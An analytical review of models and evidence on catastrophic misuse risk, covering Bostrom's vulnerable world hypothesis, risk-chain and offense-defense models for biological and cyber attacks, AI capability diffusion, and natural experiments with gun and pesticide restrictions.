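The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

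- **Limited policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

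He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Righetti's figures for intent are much lower, but they measure how many people would try one difficult method in one year, while the residual includes anyone who would use an easy method if it existed.

A technology doesn't need to be both very easy and very destructive to be a black ball. Bostrom compares a nuclear bomb and a biological weapon that each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the bomb were this easy to make, most cities would probably survive. If a single release of the biological weapon could kill billions, civilization probably wouldn't last more than a few years, because one successful group would be enough. He also describes vulnerabilities in which technology gives ordinary people or governments strong incentives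 to do damage. Morrow's overfishing and Herd's race to strike first are problems of this kind, and neither requires unusual motives.

When attacks are rare, halving the number of people who want mass destruction halves the risk. For technologies that make mass destruction easy, Bostrom estimates a reduction of only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. The number could be one, ten, a hundred or a thousand, and he treats each of these orders of magnitude as about equally likely. With 8,000 such people, civilization is devastated if the number required is anything from 1 to 8,000, a range of almost four orders of magnitude. Halving the group to 4,000 prevents this only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000, which is less than a third of one order of magnitude, or about 8% of the range.

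For the same reason, he thinks deterrence and better values can't be enough. He sees more promise in slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but mainly as a way to buy time. A general solution would need policing good enough to catch almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. If all 8,000 people in the residual tried once a year and one success were enough to cause a catastrophe, police would have to stop all but one in 800,000 attempts to keep the yearly risk to 1%. A general solution would also need global governance strong enough to stop states from attacking each other and to make every state police its own people, since a pathogen released in one country can kill people in every country.

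To illustrate such policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The system would take years to build, and there might be only days or hours of warning, so waiting for a clear threat might leave too little time. But a future dictator could also use a system built in advance and left on standby.

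Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He doesn't conclude that such surveillance or a world government would be desirable overall. He says almost nothing about their disadvantages because, he says, people already know them well.

### Objections from Hanson and Nielsen

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), objects to that last omission. He argues that a paper that looks for new benefits of stronger governance should also look for new harms, and that extreme scenarios are a poor guide to policy, just as lawyers say unusual cases make bad law. Unlikely disasters that call for more government are very hard to weigh against unlikely disasters that call for less, such as a permanent world tyranny. This is a good reason not to treat the hypothesis as an argument for a surveillance state, but it doesn't bear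 much on whether the hypothesis is true.

Hanson's other objection is that he had not seen a data series showing a steady rise in small groups' ability to do great damage, which many people attribute to guns, bombs, poisons, germs and computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who compared the lethality of weapons through history. Lethality rose dramatically up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

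A reader replied that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to develop. The reply matters more for software than for bombs, since someone who downloads an open-weight model pays none of its training cost and needs no support team. Hanson's point is still strong against anyone who claims the trend is already visible, but it is weaker against Bostrom, whose black ball would be a sudden break from the past. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, a graph of the damage done by individuals would have looked flat until the year someone set off the first bomb.

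The physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives another reason not to be very reassured by the past. He calls a cheap, simple and catastrophic technology a "recipe for ruin" and imagines a planet where one exists but nobody suspects it. The atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and the sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there. But someone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sand alight, and the fire would spread everywhere because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. (Nielsen hasn't checked the chemistry in detail.) The inhabitants could live safely for ages and still be one discovery away from ruin, because very few of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, but a person who understands the science can search for the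 dangerous ones.

Nielsen calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", roughly that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as it is. He sees a range of positions between the two and thinks many people assume the friendly view without arguing for it. Neither view can be tested in the ordinary way, because both cover all possible future technologies. Inventing a recipe for ruin would refute the friendly view, but it would be too dangerous to attempt as a test.

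He also points out that the danger of a technology depends on what else exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building codes and materials that don't burn, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on people's immunity. So the urn is somewhat misleading, since a ball's color can change after someone draws it. Bostrom allows for this when he says that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, but these changes make the order of inventions more important than it is in the urn model.

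Nielsen is reluctant to accept Panopticon-like policing and suspects there are other solutions. He asks whether surveillance could detect catastrophic plans while leaving people as free as they are now, with very strong guarantees against abuse. He is encouraged that existing systems mostly operate with little outside oversight, because that leaves obvious improvements to try. But he offers no design, and it is unclear how any guarantee would hold against a government determined to break it.

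### The risk chain model

"Easy nukes" has a single easy step. Most real attacks have many, and this changes who is likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of independent steps that an actor must complete. Actors differ in power, and powerful ones are much rarer. At each step, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve: close to zero for weak actors, rising steeply in the middle and leveling off near certainty for powerful ones. The expected number of successes from actors at a given level of power is

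number of actors × chance at step 1 × chance at step 2 × … × chance at the last step

An invented example with two groups shows what the multiplication does. A million novices each have a 10% chance at every step, and 100 experts with good funding each have a 90% chance. If all of them tried once, these would be the expected successes:

| Steps in the chain | Successes by novices | Successes by experts |
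|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 6 | 1 | 53 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 35 |

With five or more steps, the experts are the greater danger, even though novices outnumber them 10,000 to one. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same conclusion with their smoother curves. A biological attack would probably come from a powerful actor. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the greater danger.

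In the six-step case, a tool that raises a novice's chance from 10% to 20% at every step multiplies the novices' successes by 64. No tool can double the experts' successes, since they already succeed more than half the time. Help for novices can therefore increase the *number* of attacks far more, provided it covers every step. If it raises their chance to 90% at only one step, their expected successes rise from 1 to 9, still far fewer than the experts'.

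AI may let experts do more damage per attack, or do something that was impossible before, and these counts leave that out. This help can matter because the largest attacks account for most of the harm. A test of how much AI helps novices would not measure it either.

Steps also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one limits actors most. Suppose novices have only a one in 100,000 chance of completing one of the six steps. Even if AI made the other five certain, a million novices would manage ten successes. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that biology has such a barrier. In Montague's view, an agent with very large consequences must spread widely and be new to the defenders, and nobody can predict how a new organism will spread without a large research program. Only well-funded actors who mean to do harm could run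 one. He concludes that governments should look for the traces such programs leave and worry less about restricting access for large numbers of people. His argument depends on the requirement that the agent be new. Righetti's scenario involves known viruses and a lower threshold of 10,000 deaths, so they could both be right about different events.

Researchers disagree about which actors deserve the most attention. In an article quoted in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Cassidy Nelson, who co-created the risk chain model, and Rebecca Hersman object that AI companies focus on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organized groups. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes most of the risk to the large number of people who would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, so it favors measures such as screening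 DNA orders and better safeguards on AI. Both positions fit the risk chain model. In the invented example, experts pose more risk than novices when the chain has six steps but less when it has four, so a technology that removes two steps would reverse the ranking.

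## Models of attack and defense when both sides gain

The models in the previous section change only what attackers can do. But a program that finds software flaws can help a network's defenders as well as its attackers. Whether harm rises then depends on how much each side gains, and even equal gains may not cancel out.

### Why the balance can tip toward attackers and then back

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They use a contest success function, a formula that relates each side's investment to the expected result of an attack:

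expected success of the attack = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, measured in dollars, troops or hours of work. Earlier writers often described the balance as a fixed ratio, such as $3 million of offense to overcome $1 million of defense. If the ratio is fixed, $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't assume a fixed ratio, so in their account the balance can change as both sides spend more.

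A wall along half a border is nearly useless because invaders can go around it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France's defense would have done notably better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

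In their model of an invasion, a front has ten points, and at most one unit of force can usefully fight at each. An attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the attacker gets 1.2 through. With five units each, the defender has 0.5 at every point and the attacker can't break through.

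Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they give four conditions that together produce it:

- A point that the defender covers fully is safe.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- Before that, the attacker can find gaps.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point.

Missile attacks on a ship probably don't meet the second condition. If the ship fires one defensive missile at each incoming missile and each stops its target 90% of the time, then on average 10 of 100 incoming missiles get past, and 100 of 1,000. The ship therefore takes more hits as both sides spend more. It can't surround itself with a solid wall of missiles, because they would interfere with each other.

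### A hundred flaws in one program

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other main model is about zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. In a simplified version, a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability x, and the defenders fix everything they find. The attacker finds 100·x flaws on average, and the defenders miss a share 1 − x of those, so

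flaws that only the attacker holds = 100 · x(1 − x)

This gives 9 flaws at x = 0.1, 25 at x = 0.5 and 9 at x = 0.9. When both sides are bad at searching, they rarely find the same flaws, so better tools mostly give the attacker more flaws to exploit. When both are very good, the defenders have already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

The effort needed for an attack follows the same curve. If one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, defenders who have put in 50 units have found half of the 100 flaws, and an attacker can expect to find a zero-day with 2 units. The defenders have then put in 25 times as much effort as the attacker needs. Once they have put in 90 units, the attacker needs 10, and the ratio falls to 9 to 1.

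Wider availability also means more attackers. The last column of this table adds nine more, each searching independently, while the defenders' chance of finding a flaw stays at x:

| x | Zero-days held by one attacker | Zero-days held by at least one of ten attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 59 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

With ten attackers, the danger is much greater at first but starts to fall sooner. It has to fall a long way before anyone is safe, because one flaw may be enough for a break-in. At x = 0.9, a single attacker is almost certain to hold at least one flaw, and at x = 0.99 the chance is still 63%.

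The result also depends on the two sides' discoveries being unrelated. If both use the same tool, they may find mostly the same flaws. At x = 0.5, if the defenders find 80% of whatever the attacker finds, the attacker is left with 10 zero-days instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may have this effect, which would favor defense. By contrast, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that a flaw defenders find is unlikely to be one that attackers also have, so defensive searching achieves little. This holds in the model when x is low. At x = 0.1, the two sides have only one flaw in common.

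Finding a flaw protects defenders only if they fix it. If they fix only a share s of the flaws they find, the attacker can use 100 · x(1 − s·x) flaws. With s = 0.5, that gives 9.5 at x = 0.1, 37.5 at x = 0.5 and 49.5 at x = 0.9. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, better tools on both sides always help the attacker. Flaws in hardware, old medical devices and abandoned software could easily fall in this range.

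The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. But programmers add them constantly, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. They consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

### Why leaders stay ahead as capabilities spread

So far the two sides have had equally good tools, but defenders may get the best ones first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how AI capabilities spread as training becomes cheaper. A developer spends i dollars, which buy f_h(i) computing operations, and the training method turns those operations into performance:

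performance = f(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips and training methods improve, so the same money buys more performance each year: fₜ₊₁(i) > fₜ(i). Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that every budget, including the largest, achieves more. The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

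In an invented example, performance is log₁₀(efficiency × dollars), so it rises by one point whenever efficiency or spending grows tenfold:

| Efficiency | Company spending $100 million | University spending $1 million | Hobbyist spending $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 13 | 11 | 8 |

If a dangerous capability appears at a performance of 8, the company has it first, then the university, and eventually the hobbyist, but by then the company is at 13. In reality, leading companies have also widened the gap by raising their spending, from about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4, and by increasingly keeping their best methods secret. Publishing or stealing a model's weights narrows the gap, since the hobbyist can then use the company's model without paying to train it.

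The lead helps defenders only if they can use the leader's model. In the 100-flaw example, suppose defenders with the newest model find 60% of flaws and attackers with an older one find 30%. The attackers then hold 12 zero-days, compared with 21 if both sides had the older model. If the attackers later reach 60% and the defenders 90%, the number falls to 6.

Pilz and colleagues describe two exceptions. One is a performance ceiling, where further improvement is impossible or useless. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better-funded developer has little left to gain, and others catch up. If no model could find more than 60% of flaws, both sides would eventually reach that limit, and the attackers' zero-days would return to 24. Leaders might still have an advantage because they can afford to run more copies.

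The other exception is a field that favors offense so strongly that a better model can't make up for it. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Biology may also be an exception to the rule that large developers discover dangers first, since training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

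According to Pilz and colleagues, society's ability to protect itself depends on the diffusion lag, which is the time a capability takes to spread from the leaders to malicious users. Researchers can measure this lag by testing models of different ages and sizes. A long lag helps little if the leaders don't look for dangerous capabilities or don't tell anyone about them.

### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

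Capabilities also spread when scientists publish how something works. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing its larger GPT-2 language models because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that this custom works because of features of software that other fields may not share.

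Publication helps an attacker who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its limits depend on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight mostly helps people who were nearly capable of reaching it themselves. Finished code helps people with much less skill, and trained weights help those who can't pay for training.

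Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, because everyone in a field could make the same excuse at once.

Disclosing a danger benefits defenders if they didn't already know about it, a good solution exists, and the solution can reach everyone who needs it. Software usually meets these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection.

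Biology is often different. A paper on how to make a virus may help an attacker even if nobody can turn it into a vaccine, and HIV still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. The case for publishing is stronger where scientists can develop a treatment reasonably quickly. Some physical systems are also hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case, since plans for a centrifuge that enriches uranium don't help anyone build a better shelter against a nuclear attack.

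Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are on average harder to change than software, although they expect some solution to exist in many cases. For example, criminals have used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to deceive a company over the phone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which is usually useful. Software that detects fakes might help, but checking every call could require surveillance, and attackers can train their systems to avoid detection.

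This reasoning applies better to voice imitation than to the flaw-finder, which attacks software that people can patch. But publishing a flaw-finder is riskier than publishing a single flaw, because a researcher who finds one flaw can warn the software's maker first, while a public flaw-finder lets everyone look for thousands of flaws before anyone has written the patches. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security, so it leaves out the broader consequences of open research, most of which they consider beneficial.

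### Whether societies adapt

A more general argument is that the balance rarely shifts for long, because people with something to lose will pay to protect it. Forecasters who expected civilization to collapse when oil ran short made the mistake of projecting higher prices without the substitutes that those prices would encourage. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy wouldn't simply lose its carriers. It would buy any defense that worked and cost less than losing them. The price of a new weapon to its target is therefore roughly the smaller of two amounts:

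cost to the target = min(expected loss without a new defense, cost of an adequate defense)

The more valuable the target, the more its owner can afford to spend on defense. This is a good objection to any forecast in which attackers gain a new tool and nobody reacts. It applies to the calculation in the previous section, because that calculation held the chance of success constant as a capability spread from a thousand specialists to ten million people.

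But adaptation takes time. Accurate long-range rifles had existed for many decades when a gunman killed President Kennedy in an open car in 1963. The losses during such a delay can take years to make up. In the earlier invented example, the flaw-finder's release adds 400 break-ins a year, and owners who check their own software prevent 600 a year. If the owners take two years to start, there are 800 extra break-ins. After that there are 200 fewer each year than before the release, so making up for the extra 800 takes another four years.

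That may be acceptable for break-ins, but it may not be for an engineered plague, because later improvements don't bring back the dead and a collapsed civilization can't adapt. The argument also holds only if an affordable defense exists, and in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario none does.

The person at risk is not always the one who can pay for better defenses. A hospital that depends on an old scanner can't rewrite the scanner's software, and the manufacturer may lose little if the hospital shuts down. Large companies can adapt while attackers move on to small ones, so average losses may look stable even as some people become much less safe. The founder of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told Computer Weekly that attackers and defenders can stay in balance, but only with many years of sustained effort and good policy. The founder was most worried about new actors gaining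 access to powerful tools.

### Which side can use AI sooner

In computer security, people have argued for decades about which side has the advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side and considered how AI might change them:

| Reasons defenders may have the advantage | Reasons attackers may have the advantage |
|---|---|
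| They design the systems they protect | One success can be enough |
| They can limit damage, for instance with backups | They choose whom to attack |
| They can monitor their own networks | They choose when to attack |
| They can run powerful computers on site | They choose what to aim for |
| Attackers must get past every layer of defense | Targets are easy to find |
| They outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Defenders must keep their systems running |
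| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk retaliation | Developers repeat the same mistakes in many systems |
| Most attacks are illegal | Many systems depend on the same component |

Lohn doesn't add up these arguments, and concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer about AI. Some of the arguments get stronger for both sides. If AI gives every small organization the skills of a large company's security team, there will be fewer easy targets. But AI can also give unskilled attackers more expertise and let them make many more attempts.

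Sharing the flaws they find helps defenders a lot in the 100-flaw model. If ten groups of defenders each find 10% of the flaws and pool their results, they find 65, and an attacker who also finds 10% is left with about 3.5 zero-days, instead of 9 without sharing. Defenders can also run a large AI model on their own computers, while an intruder running one inside their network risks discovery.

One of Lohn's examples shows how an attacker with an inferior AI can still win. The defender's AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while the attacker's finds only a thousand, but the attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If the attacker's thousand are a random selection of all weaknesses, a defender that has fixed 99.9% of all weaknesses has only a 37% chance of having fixed every one the attacker found. But if the better AI finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker has no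 weakness left to exploit. The outcome therefore depends on how much the two AIs' discoveries overlap, as well as on which AI is better.

Two of the attackers' advantages in the table come from defenders' bureaucracy and their need to keep systems running, which slow their adoption of new tools. An attacker can try new software the day it comes out, while a defender may have to get a purchase approved, test the product and schedule a time to restart the network. This caution is reasonable, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. Lohn points out that when approvals are the slowest step, faster progress in AI benefits attackers more than defenders.

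David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, took this further in September 2026 in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarizes his argument:

1. Attackers' problems are mostly technical and have a clear measure of success, since an attack program either works or doesn't. Automated tools do well with this kind of feedback.
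2. Defensive work often has no such measure.
3. A failed attack usually costs the attacker little, while a defensive mistake can shut down the system it was meant to protect.
4. So a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.
5. Defenders therefore can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

The second step is weaker for some defensive tasks than for others. A programmer can test whether a patch stops an attack, and Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after a June 2026 warning from Western intelligence agencies. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on with the NCSC, describes how AI could help defenders strengthen their systems and detect threats. Chismon's argument is most convincing for the installation of patches, which thousands of organizations have to carry out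 on computers that have to keep working. According to The Record, the NCSC has also warned of a "patch wave", in which new flaws come to light faster than most organizations can fix them. In the 100-flaw model, a patch wave would lower the share of flaws that defenders fix, and if that share is below one half, the balance never tips back.

Chismon says autonomous AI defense isn't ready, but he doesn't think defenders should wait for it. He recommends improving security by traditional means and starting with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarizing reports of new threats for human analysts. For riskier uses, the NCSC suggests judging each action by its reach, its impact, whether it is reversible, how critical the system is and how predictable the result is. By these criteria, an AI agent might disconnect one suspicious laptop without asking, because a technician can reconnect it in a minute,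 but it would need permission to change the firewall for an entire hospital.

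## Natural experiments with guns, pesticides and attack software

The models in the last two sections leave out how much harm people still do after one means becomes harder to get. Researchers can estimate this only from evidence, such as what happened when access changed in the past. Governments have restricted guns and pesticides many times, police have shut down websites that sell cyberattacks, and hackers have published tools that only a few people had before.

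Suppose a restriction stops N deaths a year by one means. A share s of the people it stops turn to something else, which is r times as likely to kill. Then

deaths prevented = N × (1 − s × r)

If N is 100 and half of these people switch to something half as deadly, the restriction prevents 75 deaths, but if they all switch to something equally deadly, it prevents none. A study that counts only deaths by the restricted means measures N, which can be large even when the restriction saves hardly anyone.

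### Caliber and death in Boston

The slogan that people, not guns, kill people is partly an empirical claim that an attacker who means to kill will succeed with any weapon, which would make s × r about 1. In 1972 the criminologist Franklin Zimring tested this by comparing fatal shootings with nonfatal ones. Braga and Cook (2018) recount in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury* that he found similar victims, attackers and circumstances in both groups, but that larger-caliber guns, which fire wider bullets, killed more often. Zimring concluded that whether a victim died depended heavily on chance and on the power of the gun. Skeptics answered that the attackers most determined to kill might choose larger-caliber guns.

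Braga and Cook repeated the test with Boston police files from 2010 to 2014, comparing 220 shooting victims who died with a sample of 291 who survived. They knew the caliber in 367 of these cases. They checked whether caliber was linked to possible signs of the shooter's skill or determination, such as the reason for the attack, the number of shots, or the number and location of the wounds. They found no link, as one would expect if the guns had been handed out at random.

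The odds of death were 2.3 times as high with medium-caliber guns as with small-caliber ones, and 4.5 times as high with large-caliber ones. Braga and Cook calculated that if every attacker had used a small-caliber gun and nothing else had changed, Boston would have had 39.5% fewer gun homicides. In the formula, this means everyone switches (s = 1), but the substitute is only about 60% as deadly as the guns actually used.

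Those odds come from a statistical model that adjusts for the victim's characteristics and the place of the shooting. The raw counts give smaller ratios, about 1.5 and 3. If the survivors outside the sample and the cases with unknown caliber resembled the rest, roughly 12% of people hit by a small-caliber bullet died, compared with 16% for medium and 29% for large. Replacing all the larger guns with small-caliber ones would then have cut deaths by about a third, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the adjustments. But it assumes that attackers with bigger guns weren't more determined in ways police files don't record.

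The study starts from shootings that happened, so it can't show how many of these attackers would have used a knife, or given up, without a gun. Experts disagree widely about this. In a RAND survey that Braga and Cook cite, gun policy specialists estimated what share of prevented gun homicides would happen anyway by other means. The median answer was 90% among those who favored permissive laws and 20% among those who favored restrictive ones. A law that stopped 100 gun homicides would save 10 lives by the first estimate and 80 by the second.

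### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

Pesticides offer a cleaner test than guns, because a government can remove a product from every shop at once and few households keep a supply that lasts for decades. Sri Lanka's suicide rate rose from about 17 per 100,000 people in 1977 to 47 in 1995, one of the highest in the world, and then fell to 24 by 2005, according to *Policymaking 'under the radar'*, a study of the country's pesticide regulation. *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* attributes the earlier rise to the spread of pesticides among small farmers. Sri Lanka therefore shows both what happened when pesticides became common and what happened when the government withdrew the most dangerous ones. Most natural experiments show only a withdrawal, but the worry about AI is mostly that dangerous capabilities will become common.

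The government banned the most toxic products in stages between 1984 and 1997. David Gunnell and colleagues published the main early analysis in 2007, comparing the fall in suicides with other changes in the country. The fall followed regulation more closely than it followed employment, divorce, civil conflict or the total amount of pesticide in use. The comparison with total pesticide use suggests that suicides fell because the products became less toxic, not because fewer people had pesticide at home. Better medical care may also have saved lives.

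*Prospective policy analysis*, another study of Sri Lankan policy, reports that self-poisoning remained a considerable burden while deaths fell. Many people in a crisis apparently still took whatever was at hand, but they were now more likely to survive it. As in Boston, the act stayed the same but the means became less deadly.

Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, studied a later round of bans, in which Sri Lanka phased out three more products between 2008 and 2011. They used police records to project the trend of 2001 to 2010 forward, and then compared the projection with what happened:

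| Suicides | Rate per 100,000 in 2011 | Rate per 100,000 in 2015 | Deaths in 2015 compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 8.5 | 4.2 | 937 fewer |
| By other means | 9.9 | 10.1 | 394 more |
| All | 18.3 | 14.3 | 495 fewer |

(The last column doesn't add up exactly because Knipe and colleagues fitted a separate model for each row.) On these figures, a little under half of the lives that the bans might have saved were lost to other means, so s × r was between 0.4 and 0.5. But the 95% range for the total is wide, from 191 to 828 fewer deaths, and in one passage the paper gives the increase in other suicides as 645 instead of 394.

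It is also uncertain whether people really switched to other methods. The rate of suicide by other means barely changed between 2011 and 2015, and it counts as an increase only when compared with a projection that assumes its earlier fall would have continued. If that fall was ending for some unrelated reason, fewer people switched than the table implies. Knipe and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop in pesticide deaths and found them weak. Unemployment was falling steadily, with no sudden change to match the drop in deaths. Total pesticide use dipped and then partly recovered in 2013, while deaths kept falling.

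Other countries show a similar pattern. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies. In the better recent studies, pesticide bans reduced pesticide suicides by 28 to 61% and all suicides by 7 to 45%. Bans worked better than licensing, and the only adequately sized study of limiting access without a ban found no reduction in self-poisoning.

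Steeg and colleagues also found that how much people switch to other methods depends on which method is restricted. After 13 countries made household gas less toxic, suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and didn't change in three. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, mostly for failings such as not registering a plan in advance, though the main reviews of pesticide bans scored better.

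### The dispute over Australia's gun law

In 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia responded with the National Firearms Agreement, which banned several types of gun, including rapid-firing rifles, and bought back about 650,000 of them. Researchers have since analyzed much the same death records and still disagree about the law's effects.

*Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*, an early and favorable study, found that firearm deaths, firearm suicides and firearm homicides all fell at least twice as fast after the law as before it. Total homicides followed the same pattern, which is evidence against people switching to other weapons. Macquarie University's *Australia 20 years after gun reform no mass shootings, declining firearm deaths* summarizes a follow-up study, which found that firearm deaths fell by an average of 3% a year before the law and 5% a year after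 it. After 20 years, that difference would leave about a third fewer firearm deaths a year than the old trend. But the change for firearm homicides was too small to distinguish from chance.

Researchers dispute the law's effect mainly because firearm deaths in Australia were already falling before 1996. With only one country and one change in the law to study, every estimate depends on what the researcher thinks would have happened otherwise. Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, found a significant effect on firearm suicide but none on firearm homicide or accidents. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* searched the records for sudden breaks without assuming when they should occur, and found no large effect of the law. That method detects abrupt drops well but is poor at detecting a decline that gradually speeds up, which is what the favorable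 studies describe.

A different approach is to compare Australia with a weighted mix of other countries. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a study that did this with 28 countries. Homicide fell in Australia relative to the mix, but road deaths, which the law shouldn't have affected, did not. Suicide did not change significantly. These results are nearly the reverse of what Baker and McPhedran found, which is a reason to be cautious about citing a single study of the Australian law for either side.

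*The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) compared firearm deaths with deaths by other means. It reports that suicides by other means were falling by 4.4% a year, which counts against substitution, since people switching methods should have pushed that number up. The fall also means that something other than gun control was reducing suicides, and the same thing may explain part of the drop in firearm suicides. Gilmour and his colleagues, who carried out the study, concluded that broader legal changes in 1991 probably did more than the famous law of 1996 (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2018).

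In a RAND review, *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, Ramchand and Saunders judge that the strongest evidence is consistent with reductions in firearm suicides, mass shootings and killings of women. The result for mass shootings is the easiest to believe, because the law removed the guns that make it possible to shoot many people quickly. By 2016 Australia had gone 20 years without a shooting that killed five or more people. Such shootings are rare, though, so the long gap is weaker evidence of the law's effect than it seems.

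### Gun laws in the United States and Canada

American states pass gun laws at different times, so researchers can compare dozens of changes. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) analyzed ten kinds of law across all 50 states over about four decades. Few of these laws had a clear effect alone. Five years after the laws took effect, the most restrictive combination was associated with 20% fewer firearm deaths than the most permissive one. Under the study's model, there is an 80% probability that the true figure is between 10% and 28%. Schell and colleagues found no meaningful offsetting rise in deaths without firearms, although the effects on all suicides and all homicides were somewhat smaller than on those with guns.

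Their results differ by type of law. Background checks, minimum ages and waiting periods, which restrict who can get a gun and how soon, were together associated with 12% fewer firearm suicides but no visible reduction in firearm homicides. Rules on storing guns away from children, carrying them in public and using them in self-defense were associated with 20% fewer firearm homicides. So the laws that most directly change availability seem to have reduced suicide, while the laws associated with fewer homicides mostly govern what owners do with guns they already have. One likely reason is that people who expect to need a gun for crime can get one without going through a licensed dealer.

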